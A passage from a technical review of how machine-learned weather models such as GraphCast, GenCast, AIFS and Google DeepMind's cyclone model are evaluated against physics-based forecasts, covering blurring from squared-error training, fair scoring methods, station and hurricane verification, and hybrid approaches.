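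GenCast did the same for ensembles two years later. Price and colleagues compared 50-member GenCast ensembles with ECMWF's 50-member ensemble, ENS, throughout 2019. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. Its largest gains, 10 to 30%, were mostly in the first three to five days. Its spread-skill ratio was just under 1, about as good as ENS's. Price and colleagues note that the targets are not independent, because a model that forecasts pressure well will usually forecast wind well too.

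Alet and colleagues used GenCast, a learned model, as the main baseline for FGN instead of the physics-based ENS. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a November 2026 review of 73 studies, describes it as settled that learned models match or beat physics-based ones on most average scores, but contested whether they do so for extremes. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* ranks both kinds of model daily on current forecasts, so no developer can have seen the outcomes in advance.

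### Why squared error rewards blurred forecasts

Suppose a storm will bring a 20 m/s gust to either place A or place B, with equal chances, while the other place stays calm. A forecast that puts the gust at A is exactly right half the time. Otherwise it misses by 20 m/s at both places, for a summed squared error of 20² + 20² = 800, so its expected error is 400. A forecast of 10 m/s at both places always misses by 10 m/s at each, for an error of 10² + 10² = 200. The second forecast has half the expected error, even though neither place will have a 10 m/s wind and it gives no warning of a 20 m/s gust.

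A sharp forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place loses points twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting one that did not happen. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and a vague forecast avoids it.

An ensemble can represent the uncertainty without blurring. Suppose half the members put the gust at A and half at B. At either place, the members miss by 10 on average, and two random members differ by 10 on average. The CRPS is the average miss minus half the average difference, or 10 − 5 = 5. The sharp and blurred single forecasts each have an average absolute error of 10, and so a CRPS of 10.

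| Forecast | Expected summed squared error | CRPS per place |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at A, 0 at B | 400 | 10 |
| 10 at both | 200 | 10 |
| Half the members each way | 200 (for the average of the members) | 5 |

Scoring each place separately does not penalize impossible combinations, a weakness that FGN's developers had to guard against. An ensemble in which half the members put the gust at both places and the other half put it at neither would also score 5, though none of their forecasts could happen.

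The blurred forecast in the example is the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes possible given the starting state. Training on squared error pushes a network towards this average, which becomes smoother as uncertainty grows with lead time.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show how much a model can gain this way. Let the true anomaly vary with a standard deviation of 1, and let the forecast have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

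σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is lowest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast with realistic variability (σ = 1) has an error of 1, the same as always forecasting the average. Halving every anomaly reduces the error to 0.75, without any better knowledge of the weather. Small features are the hardest to predict, so a network weakens them most. Subich and colleagues followed a 1° version of GraphCast through its training and saw this happen at a wavelength of 400 km. The strength of the features fell quickly to match the correlation, then recovered only as far as the network learned to predict them.

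Averaging affects some quantities more than others. If a 10 m/s wind is equally likely to blow from the west or the east, the average wind is zero. Rasp and colleagues found that GraphCast's wind speeds became too low on average as the lead time grew, although its forecasts of the west–east and south–north components had no such bias. The effect is most striking for rainfall, which is patchy. WeatherBench 2 scores whether a forecast puts rainfall in the correct category of dry, light or heavy, and HRES did best on that score while the blurrier models did worse, the reverse of their order by RMSE.

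### Measuring the blur

A power spectrum shows how much of the variation in a weather map comes from features of each size. The calculation splits the map into waves and labels them by wavenumber, the number of waves that fit around the Earth. Wavenumber 200 corresponds to a wavelength of about 200 km. A blurred map has too little variation at high wavenumbers.

*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) examined the energy spectra of six months of forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. The spectra of forecasts from the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, barely changed with lead time and followed ERA5 down to about 200 km. Pangu-Weather's energy fell below ERA5's at wavelengths of about 500 to 700 km, although its grid points are only 28 km apart, and much of the loss occurred in the first 24 hours. The loss affects forecasts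 of cyclones because they are small. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather forecast a central pressure of 986 hPa for Typhoon Doksuri and the IFS forecast 957 hPa. The actual pressure was 944 hPa.

Bonavita concluded that blurring explains at least part of Pangu-Weather's advantage in average scores. But the model did not behave quite like a conditional mean, because its forecasts were smoother than the average of ECMWF's ensemble on the first day and less smooth at five days. One reason may be that its developers trained separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours and none for longer steps, so training did not teach the model how uncertain a five-day forecast should be.

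Evaluators often summarize a spectrum with a single number, the effective resolution, which is the smallest scale at which a model still has realistic energy. This number depends on the threshold for lost energy. Subich and colleagues use a loss of 25%, while *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) uses a loss of more than half at five wavenumbers in a row. Estimates for Pangu-Weather also differ. Bonavita found too little energy below 500 to 700 km, while *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) cites an analysis that found too little below 1,000 km. Figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

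### Reducing it

Subich and colleagues changed the training score instead of the network. They began by rewriting squared error as a sum over wavenumbers:

squared error = Σ [ (√P − √Q)² + 2·√(PQ)·(1 − C) ]

Here P is the forecast's energy at that scale, Q is the analysis's energy, and C is the coherence, which measures how well the forecast's features line up with the real ones. The first term penalizes features of the wrong strength, and the second penalizes features in the wrong place. Because the second term contains √(PQ), a network can shrink it just by reducing P. Subich and colleagues replaced √(PQ) with the larger of P and Q. With this change, weakening a feature below its real strength increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

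They then trained a finished GraphCast model further with the new score, which took about 26 GPU-days. For five-day forecasts, the original model had an effective resolution of 1,250 km and the retrained one 160 km, but the two figures use different criteria. The first is the scale at which the original model had lost 25% of its energy. The retrained model never lost that much in the same way, and its figure is the scale at which its longer forecasts start to have too much energy. In the 2022 cyclone season, the original model's storms were too weak and got weaker with lead time, while the retrained model's storms stayed as strong as those in ECMWF's analyses. The two models predicted the storms' positions equally well.

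A network could produce a realistic spectrum just by adding random small-scale noise. To check for this, Subich and colleagues combined nine forecasts started 12 hours apart into a makeshift ensemble. The retrained model had a better CRPS, and the error of the ensemble average hardly changed, so the added detail varied usefully with the weather. They say that this does not guarantee physical plausibility and that they have not tested the model in an altered climate.

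Most developers have moved to probabilistic models instead. Each GenCast forecast is one possible state of the weather, and Price and colleagues found that its spectrum closely matched ERA5's both one day and 15 days ahead. The average of the GenCast ensemble was blurred, as an average of differing forecasts should be. However, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, which is also trained probabilistically, has too little energy at small scales and an unnatural transition between the scales that its equation solver handles and those that its neural network handles.

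### Unequal starting states and references

Early comparisons usually started learned models from ERA5 and physics-based ones from operational analyses. ERA5 isn't needed in real time, so at some hours it can use later observations. Its analysis for 00:00 UTC includes observations up to 09:00, whereas the operational analysis stops at 03:00. Lam and colleagues avoided this advantage by starting GraphCast at 06:00 and 18:00, when ERA5 also looks only three hours ahead. They found that the longer look-ahead could change GraphCast's RMSE by up to 5%, which is sizeable compared with its 7 to 14% lead over the physics-based forecast. WeatherBench 2 starts forecasts at 00:00 and 12:00, partly because some of the reference forecasts exist only for those hours.

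Rasp and colleagues included versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from operational analyses, and their scores were very similar to those of the versions that start from ERA5. The advantage of starting from ERA5 therefore does not account for the overall result.

Scoring each model against its own reference is a second source of unfairness, because learned models can score better by reproducing ERA5's errors, and HRES can score better by sharing the errors of its own system's analyses. For some extremes, the choice of reference can reverse the ranking.

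Neural models trained on squared error also have an advantage on RMSE because their training directly reduces it, whereas physics-based models are not built for that purpose. To test how much this mattered, Lam and colleagues fitted a blurring filter to the forecasts of both GraphCast and HRES to make each model's RMSE as low as possible. The share of targets on which GraphCast beat HRES fell only from 90.3% to 88.0%. Blurring therefore accounts for little of GraphCast's lead by this measure, but the test does not show how much it contributed to Pangu-Weather's.

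### Post-processing every forecast before comparing

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) propose a more general remedy in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*. Weather services usually correct raw model output statistically before publishing it, a step known as post-processing. Gneiting and colleagues apply the same automatic correction to each single forecast and then score the results with CRPS.

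The method takes all the forecasts and outcomes for one place, variable and lead time, and assigns a probability distribution to each forecast value. A higher forecast must never get a lower distribution. Of all the sets of distributions that obey this rule, the method selects the one with the lowest average CRPS, and that average is the potential CRPS. Consistently exaggerating or weakening the forecasts does not affect the score, since only the order of the forecast values matters. In a simulation, Gneiting and colleagues gave four imaginary models the same information but had them report different summaries of it, such as the mean or the value exceeded one time in ten. Their RMSEs ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, but all four had a potential CRPS of 3.52.

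In the gust example, the method removes the reward for blurring. Suppose the situation recurs many times and the sharp forecaster picks A or B at random. At each place, the chance of a gust is then 50% whether the forecast is 20, 0 or the blurred 10. After post-processing, both forecasters have a CRPS of 5, which is right because neither knew where the gust would fall.

Gneiting and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES on the WeatherBench 2 test year. They started all three from ECMWF's operational analyses and scored them against the same analyses. GraphCast was best for surface pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but lost to it on temperature. When the learned models started from ERA5 instead, whether they beat HRES on temperature depended on which analysis the forecasts were scored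 against, and the difference was not statistically significant at very many grid points. GraphCast's lead is therefore robust for pressure and wind, but less certain for temperature when the models start from different states.

The potential CRPS of HRES also came close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, which suggests that the correction is realistic. However, the method fits the correction on the same data that it scores and needs hundreds of forecasts per location. It also evaluates one variable at one location at a time, so it cannot detect a physically impossible map. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) extends the method to extreme events.

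Gneiting and colleagues consider training on the evaluation score much less of a problem for ensembles, because the standard probabilistic scores all reward the narrowest forecast distribution that is still calibrated. Post-processing could still affect the comparison between ensembles, though. Price and colleagues compared the raw output of GenCast and ENS, and Rasp and colleagues cite studies in which post-processing improved the CRPS of physics-based forecasts by up to 20%. GenCast's largest gains were 10 to 30%. It is unclear how much of its lead would remain if both ensembles were post-processed in the same way, since GenCast might improve too.

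### WP-MIP: many models from the same starting state

The World Meteorological Organization supports a larger comparison, the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and first results. Eleven institutions have contributed physics-based, learned or hybrid models. Each model makes 122 ten-day forecasts, one every three days throughout 2024. The project uses that year because many learned models were trained on data that runs through 2022 or a little later. It puts the results on a 0.25° grid, much finer than that of WeatherBench 2.

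Each institution can run its model twice, once from its own analysis and once from ECMWF's. The runs from ECMWF's analysis compare models from the same starting state, and the difference between one model's two runs shows how much the starting state matters. The project also scores every forecast against analyses from five centres, so no model is judged only against its own centre's analysis.

The first results are for temperature at 500 hPa, the level with about half the atmosphere's mass below it. Every physics-based model improved when it started from ECMWF's analysis, and the German weather service's model became indistinguishable from ECMWF's own. A good part of ECMWF's usual lead among physics-based models therefore comes from its starting states. Three learned models built on GraphCast's design had errors close to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, and ECMWF's own learned model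 did better. The learned models' lead here is smaller than one would expect from the 90% headline, though these results cover only one variable at one height.

The Canadian and American learned models also had smaller errors three to seven days ahead when they started from ECMWF's analysis. They may have benefited from a better starting state, or they may work best on data that resembles their training data, which came from ERA5 and ECMWF analyses. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect the German learned model to help settle this, because its training data came from the German system.

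China's model, trained on forecasts up to ten days long, had the lowest RMSE beyond day seven. But its spectra show that by day ten it had lost energy even in features 8,000 km across, and it resembled an ensemble average. The German model, trained only on single three-hour steps, kept the most energy of the learned models, but its errors grew faster. All the learned models lost substantial energy at wavelengths below about 2,000 km.

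Hybrid models avoided much of this loss of detail. The ones in WP-MIP run a physics-based model and continually pull its largest features, those longer than 2,000 to 2,500 km, towards a learned forecast. The physics-based model supplies the smaller features. The Canadian and British hybrids matched the RMSE of ECMWF's physics-based model, but their RMSE was 0.1 to 0.2 °C higher than that of the learned forecasts that guided them. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute this difference to the restored detail and the double penalty that comes with it.

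WP-MIP does not yet include ensembles, so these results cover only single forecasts and leave out models such as GenCast and FGN, which were designed to avoid blurring.

### A learned test of realism

RMSE cannot detect unrealistic maps, and a spectrum detects only some of them, because even a map of random noise could have a perfect spectrum. In *Every Fixed Metric Has a Blind Spot*, Elberkennou, Demler and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, which they call a critic, to tell forecasts from real weather. The critic is given four surface fields from either ERA5 or the model under test, and it learns whatever distinguishes the two. The more easily it can tell them apart, the less realistic the model's output is.

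The first test used ERA5 maps damaged in five ways: blurring, a checkerboard pattern, added fine-scale noise, a splice between hemispheres, and fields that did not belong together. None of four existing measures both detected every kind of damage and gave worse scores as the damage increased. A measure based on spectra detected the blurring, the checkerboard and the noise, but missed the splice and the mismatched fields, since each piece was realistic on its own. The critic detected all five kinds and gave worse scores as the damage increased.

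Elberkennou and colleagues then tested real forecasts for 2020. Those from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two other learned models became less realistic as lead time increased from six hours to eight days. Forecasts from HRES and the older IFS version used to produce ERA5 did not, so realism need not decline as forecasts get longer. The realism of SWIFT, another learned model, also stayed roughly level, possibly because of how it generates forecasts.

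The critic measures only realism. It never compares a forecast with the weather that followed, so a real map from the wrong day would pass. Its score also depends on which flaws the small network learns most easily, and each forecasting model needs its own critic.

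## Checks against instruments, and results in daily forecasting

Most of the scores so far compare a gridded forecast with a gridded analysis. People who use forecasts need to know in advance about the wind at a particular harbour or the landfall of a particular hurricane. Testing models for this use means comparing their forecasts with measurements instead of analyses, and starting each forecast from the analysis available that day, because ERA5 is released too late.

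### Wind and temperature at weather stations

A station test adds an error that a global model cannot remove, because the average over a grid box is not the wind at one spot. If the forecast's own error and this mismatch are independent, they combine as

station RMSE² = grid RMSE² + mismatch²

where the mismatch is the typical difference between the box average and the station. Suppose model A has a grid RMSE of 1.5 m/s, model B has 1.8 m/s, and the mismatch is 2.5 m/s. A's error is 17% lower than B's on the grid but only about 5% lower at the station (2.9 against 3.1 m/s). Two models can therefore nearly tie at stations even though one forecasts the large-scale wind better.

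Bremnes, Nipen and Seierstad (2023), in *Evaluation of forecasts by a global data-driven weather model*, ran an early test of this kind at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, comparing Pangu-Weather with physics-based models at 183 Norwegian stations for forecasts up to 60 hours ahead. Pangu-Weather's average error was lower than that of HRES and ENS for temperature and slightly higher for wind, though starting from ERA5 may have helped it. MEPS, a regional physics-based model with a grid spacing of 2.5 km, beat all three on both variables. The global models' winds varied only about 70% as much as the measured winds, and their strongest wind of the year was on average about 6 m/s too weak.

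Bremnes and colleagues then trained a small neural network for each model on its 2021 forecasts, to correct the errors typical of each station, and tested it on the 2022 forecasts. The correction cut the global models' errors by up to about half. It helped MEPS less, because MEPS had fewer systematic errors. The models' ranking hardly changed.

*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) tested wind forecasts up to three days ahead in a region that is harder to forecast. It used seven years of measurements from 12 stations among fjords and mountains. GraphCast and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 both beat HRES when scored against ERA5. Against the stations, HRES was narrowly ahead, with an RMSE of 2.89 m/s compared with 2.94 for GraphCast and 2.96 for FourCastNet 3, and only its lead over FourCastNet 3 was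 statistically significant. The learned models started from ERA5, and the study used HRES on a grid coarser than its native one, so the set-up may have favoured the learned models.

Errors varied far more between stations than between models. At Fakken, on a coastal ridge, all three models had an RMSE above 4.5 m/s. At Bardufoss, in a sheltered valley, all three were below 1.8 m/s, possibly for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues point out that a coarse model treats the area as rough mountain terrain, where friction slows the wind. It therefore forecasts weak winds, which happen to be common in the valley.

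When the measured wind was 10.8 m/s or more, all three models forecast it about 5 m/s too low on average. Some of that shortfall arises because the test includes only cases where the wind turned out strong. With cases chosen that way, even a good forecast will be too low on average and a model that always exaggerates will look best, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. FourCastNet 3 had the smallest shortfall. It also did best at Beaufort forces 5 to 8 on a score that penalizes false alarms, so its advantage there is probably real.

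Chen and colleagues also tested whether the learned models performed worse after their training data ended, in 2016 for FourCastNet 3 and 2017 for GraphCast. They extended the models' forecasts back to 2010 and found no significant difference between training years and later ones.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Dahl and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in California. When checked against winds measured at weather stations, the learned models did about as well as HRES and the Global Forecast System (GFS), NOAA's main physics-based global model. They did clearly worse than West-WRF, a high-resolution regional physics-based model. In both Norway and California, using a fine grid improved forecasts more than choosing between a learned and a physics-based global model.

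### Monsoon rainfall against satellite estimates

*GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (Luitel, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) checks GraphCast's rainfall forecasts against IMERG, a NASA product that estimates rainfall from satellite measurements, because rain gauges are too sparse to check a whole region. GraphCast learned rainfall from ERA5, which does not use these estimates. The comparison covers forecasts one to three days ahead for the June to September monsoons of 2021 to 2024.

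GraphCast predicted the timing of rainfall well over the core monsoon zone in central and eastern India, where its daily totals had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.92 with IMERG's. Its average there was too low by only 0.7 to 1.2 mm a day. But its rainfall varied too little from day to day, with about 63% of the spectral power of IMERG's, and it produced too little heavy rain. Over the Western Ghats, the mountains where the monsoon first rises, its peak rainfall was 15 to 20% too low one day ahead and 25 to 30% too low three days ahead. Luitel and colleagues attribute this to the smoothing that squared-error training produces. They did not test a physics-based model, so the study does not show whether one would have done better.

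An earlier version of the analysis reached the opposite conclusion about the average because a mistake in transferring IMERG to GraphCast's grid had roughly halved the observed rainfall, making GraphCast look about 5 mm a day too wet. Independent measurements avoid the circularity of scoring a model against its own training data, but processing them can introduce errors as large as the model's.

### Fine-tuning on operational analyses

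In daily use, a learned model starts from operational analyses, which differ from ERA5. NOAA's analyses come from a different system than ERA5 does. A network trained only on ERA5 therefore receives inputs at the first step that differ slightly from its training data.

The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which FGN's developers also used. After the main training on ERA5, developers briefly train the network on recent operational analyses. They change the parameters only a little, to adapt the network to its new inputs while keeping what it learned from decades of weather.

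*Varda-single-1.0* (Pennino, Zanetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the Swiss weather service with a 1 km grid over the Alps and a 31 km grid elsewhere. The researchers trained its forecasting network for 50,000 updates on ERA5, then for another 108,000 on ERA5 combined with a fine-grid regional reanalysis. They fine-tuned it for only 1,000 more updates on operational analyses from 2024 and 2025, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) one-sixth of the previous stage's.

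They then compared Varda with the Swiss weather service's physics-based models over a year, using both analyses and station measurements. Varda broadly matched the 1 km model up to 33 hours ahead and generally beat the 2 km model up to five days ahead. So a learned model with a fine grid can compete with a fine-grid physics-based model in mountains. Varda still forecast some local wind maxima too weakly and smoothed out showers, as expected from squared-error training.

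According to a dataset description on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, NOAA's developers fine-tuned an experimental version of GraphCast on data from March 2021 to September 2022, with NOAA's analyses as input and ERA5 as the target. This teaches the network to correct the flaws of NOAA's analyses as well as to forecast. Smith and colleagues' experiment with swapped starting states suggests that a network can learn to do this.

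Fine-tuning also ties a model to one analysis system, and that system changes with every upgrade. ECMWF upgraded the IFS and its learned model, AIFS, together in May 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* (2026).

### What ECMWF and NOAA report about their own systems

ECMWF began issuing operational forecasts from its learned model, AIFS, in 2025. It runs a single forecast and an ensemble four times a day, both with a grid spacing of about 30 km and a range of 15 days. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% smaller than those of the IFS for most variables in the medium range. AIFS also forecasts the tracks of tropical cyclones substantially better than the IFS, but tends to make the storms too weak. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*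 attributes both results partly to the smoothing in AIFS's forecasts.

Whether AIFS is more useful than HRES depends on the user. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Olivetti et al., 2026) compares the cost of protecting against extreme temperatures and winds with the losses from being unprepared. HRES caught more of the events, so it was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the damage, while AIFS was more valuable where protection is expensive because it raised fewer false alarms. The better model also varied by place and variable.

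NOAA's first operational learned model, AIGFS, went into service in December 2025. It is a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on NOAA and ECMWF analyses. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that it generally forecasts better than the GFS with about 0.3% of the computing resources, though on a coarser grid. Its forecasts of cyclone tracks in the North Atlantic and western North Pacific were significantly better five to six days ahead, but its intensity forecasts were somewhat worse. NOAA's *Change Log* lists two changes meant to improve hurricane intensity forecasts in the operational version. One is a training score based on spectra, which, like the method of Subich and colleagues, is meant to avoid the double penalty.

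The ensemble version, AIGEFS, has 31 members. Wang and colleagues, writing before the launch, called its performance comparable to that of GEFS, NOAA's physics-based ensemble. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* now reports about one extra day of skill for AIGEFS. All these comparisons come from the centres that run the systems, but those centres run both kinds of model, have reason to know which is better, and openly report the weakness in cyclone intensity.

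### Hurricane tracks

Hurricane forecasts are the most closely watched live test. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each storm in its area. After the season it compares the forecasts with the best track, a record of each storm's position and strongest wind that its specialists compile from all the evidence available afterwards. The best track is a judgement, smoothed to leave out brief wobbles, but it is not limited by any forecasting model's grid.

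The track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions. Since some storms are easier to forecast than others, the NHC also calculates skill:

skill = 100% × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for tracks is a simple statistical forecast based on the storm's current motion and the usual behaviour of past storms. In the Atlantic in 2025, the NHC's average track error 12 hours ahead was 20 nautical miles (37 km). Its skill was 52%, meaning its error was 52% smaller than the baseline's, so the baseline's average error must have been about 42 nautical miles.

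That year the NHC used learned models in its real-time forecasting for the first time, including one that Google DeepMind developed with its help. According to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble had slightly smaller track errors in the Atlantic than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts set accuracy records, but the ensemble average beat them from 48 to 120 hours. It also beat every consensus forecast, which combines several models, over that range and was clearly the best individual model in the basin. The comparison covers one season and leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because the model was not yet available.

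Google DeepMind's model extended its lead in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, published figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model had the smallest track errors of all publicly available models, and its five-day forecasts beat the NHC's by as much as 30%.

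The NHC's forecasters can see the learned models' output before they issue a forecast, so the official forecast is not a benchmark free of machine learning. Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez, who evaluated the models, are also co-authors of Google DeepMind's August 2026 *Nature* paper on its cyclone model, so the evaluation is not fully independent of the developers. However, the models made their forecasts before the storms arrived, so they could not have been tuned to the outcome.

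Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. Officials deciding on an evacuation need a steady forecast, and NHC forecasters give up some accuracy to provide one. Lowry notes that in September 2026 Google DeepMind's model had by far the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii, but at first its forecasts changed far more from one to the next than the NHC's did.

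In a study led by the University of Miami (2026), researchers compared AIFS with the IFS on Atlantic storms that had not yet formed. They concluded that AIFS, the learned model, could add useful guidance several days ahead.

### Hurricane intensity

For years, learned models were poor at forecasting the strongest wind in a cyclone. A hurricane's core is too compact for a grid with 28 km spacing, squared-error training smooths the strongest winds, and the storms in ERA5 are too weak. Checking forecasts against ERA5 could therefore hide the problem. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* notes that the ranking of models on cyclone intensity can reverse between ERA5 and best tracks. Measured against best tracks, the Chinese learned model FuXi did worse than HRES, even in a version designed for extremes.

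Global physics-based models have trouble with intensity too. Cangialosi and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model had little or no intensity skill in the Atlantic in 2025, and none in the eastern Pacific. The best physics-based intensity forecasts came from specialised regional hurricane models with much finer grids.

Google DeepMind solved much of the problem by also training on recorded storm intensities. Its *WeatherNext* (2026), the announcement of the *Nature* paper, describes a single model trained on global gridded data, in which storms are weaker than in reality, and on a historical database of nearly 5,000 storms. The developers tested the model on cyclones from 2023 and 2024 and found that, on average, its three-day forecasts of track, intensity and wind structure were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

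The live results support the claim about intensity, though less strikingly than for track. In the Atlantic in 2025, Google DeepMind's model was the best intensity model and about as skilful as the official forecasts, which beat it only at 12 and 96 hours. The season was unusually difficult, with three Category 5 hurricanes and 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in which a storm's strongest winds increase by at least 30 knots (15 m/s) within a day. In the eastern Pacific, Google DeepMind's model was the best individual model up to 48 hours ahead, and regional hurricane models were better after that. Up to early September 2026 it was again level with the NHC's forecasts, while a consensus forecast that corrects each model's known biases did best.

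Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was one of the three Category 5 storms. Google DeepMind says its model helped the NHC predict the storm's rapid intensification and landfall. Wallace Hogsett, the NHC's science operations officer, is more cautious in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. He agrees that the learned models identified the likely track and intensity very early, but says the traditional models forecast some other storms better.

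How the network does this is unclear. Its 28 km grid cannot represent the ring of violent winds around the eye, and Google DeepMind reports that a version with a 111 km grid also does well and calls the reason an open research question. The network presumably estimates the peak wind from larger features that accompanied strong storms in its training data. If so, its success depends on those relationships still holding and on the training data including storms of similar strength. The retraining experiments test the second condition directly.

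ECMWF took a less ambitious route. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, left AIFS unchanged and trained a second system to predict its errors. This system uses the forecast track and intensity along with the wind, temperature and humidity around the storm. They trained it on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on 2025:

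| 2025 cyclones | AIFS | AIFS with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average wind bias | almost −29 knots | about −2 knots |
| Average error during rapid intensification | about 70 knots | about 23 knots |

The corrected forecasts had an average error of about 11 knots, statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's cyclone model. The success of such a simple correction suggests that the AIFS forecasts already contained much of the information needed to estimate intensity. All the systems still underestimated the peak of some rapidly intensifying storms. When Maier-Gerber and colleagues described the correction in August 2026, it was not yet used in real time and applied only to the single forecast, not yet to the ensemble. In September Lowry was still warning against relying on the AIFS ensemble for hurricane intensity.

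### Combining learned and physics-based forecasts

Learned and physics-based models make different mistakes, so combining them can reduce the error. If two forecasts have equally large errors, and the correlation between those errors is r, their average has an error of

√((1 + r) / 2)

times the original. With r = 0.6, the average has an 11% smaller error than either forecast. NOAA's hybrid ensemble, HGEFS, pools the 31 members of AIGEFS with the 31 of the physics-based GEFS. Wang and colleagues report that it consistently beats both across the major variables. But adding members that share a fault carries the fault over, and the hybrid's hurricane intensity forecasts are worse than those of GEFS alone.

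An older way to combine the two approaches is to apply a learned correction to a physics-based forecast. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* cites a system for the Beijing 2022 Winter Olympics that reduced HRES's errors over complex terrain by 48% for temperature and 29% for wind speed. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology also applied its existing correction system, unchanged, to the learned model AIFS, and *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) reports improvements comparable to those for physics-based forecasts.

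The strongest live evidence for this approach comes from forecasts several weeks ahead. Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a system to correct the probabilities from ECMWF's physics-based model and AIFS. They entered it in the 2025 round of an international real-time contest endorsed by the World Meteorological Organization (ECMWF, *AI Weather Quest*, 2026). The hybrid system did best for every variable and lead time, ahead of six operational centres and AIFS.

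A learned model can also steer a physics-based one while it runs. Spectral nudging, the method behind the hybrids in WP-MIP, adds a term to the physics-based model's equations:

rate of change of x = physics + (1/τ) · L(x_learned − x)

Here L keeps only the largest features of the difference between the two forecasts, and τ sets how quickly the model moves towards the learned forecast. Husain and colleagues (2025) steered Canada's GEM model towards GraphCast in this way. GEM's forecasts improved and kept their fine detail. They also kept GEM's full set of physically consistent variables, which GraphCast does not produce. Su and colleagues (2026) combined a Chinese physics-based model with FuXi, and the combination kept FuXi's better cyclone tracks and the physics-based model's better cyclone intensities.

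A regional model can instead take a learned forecast as its boundary conditions, the weather that enters from outside its area. Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this on the July 2023 floods in northern China, a single event chosen after the fact, using Pangu-Weather in place of the GFS. Their regional model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm rainfall up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days previously.

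### Forecasting directly from observations

ECMWF is also testing a learned model that doesn't use an analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction), a version of AIFS trained only on observations from satellites, weather stations, ships, buoys, aircraft and weather balloons, arranged on a grid. To make a forecast, the network processes the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows, building an internal representation of the atmosphere, and then continues forward in time. It predicts what the instruments will measure.

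ECMWF connected AI-DOP to its live stream of observations after experiments on past cases produced skilful forecasts several days ahead. Two versions run every day, with grid spacings of about 100 km and 30 km, and can deliver a forecast within minutes of the latest observations. New observations arrive every ten minutes, so AI-DOP could in principle produce forecasts every hour or even every half hour. It currently uses only a limited part of the available observations.

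Because AI-DOP is not trained on ERA5, it need not reproduce errors created by ERA5's physics-based system, but bad observations can affect it more directly. Data assimilation can check each report against a short physics-based forecast, which is how it rejected most of the late readings from Ethiopia. AI-DOP has no such forecast, and ECMWF names real-time quality control as one of the main challenges, along with data gaps, delays and instrument changes.

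## Forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Category 5 hurricanes are too rare to give firm statistics on how learned models handle weather beyond their training data. Local records of heat, cold and wind are far more common, and in 2026 two research groups reached opposite conclusions from large samples of them. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported that HRES forecast records better than three learned models. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues reported that two learned ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble, ENS. The groups tested different models on different years, and much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the forecasts.

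### HRES against three learned models

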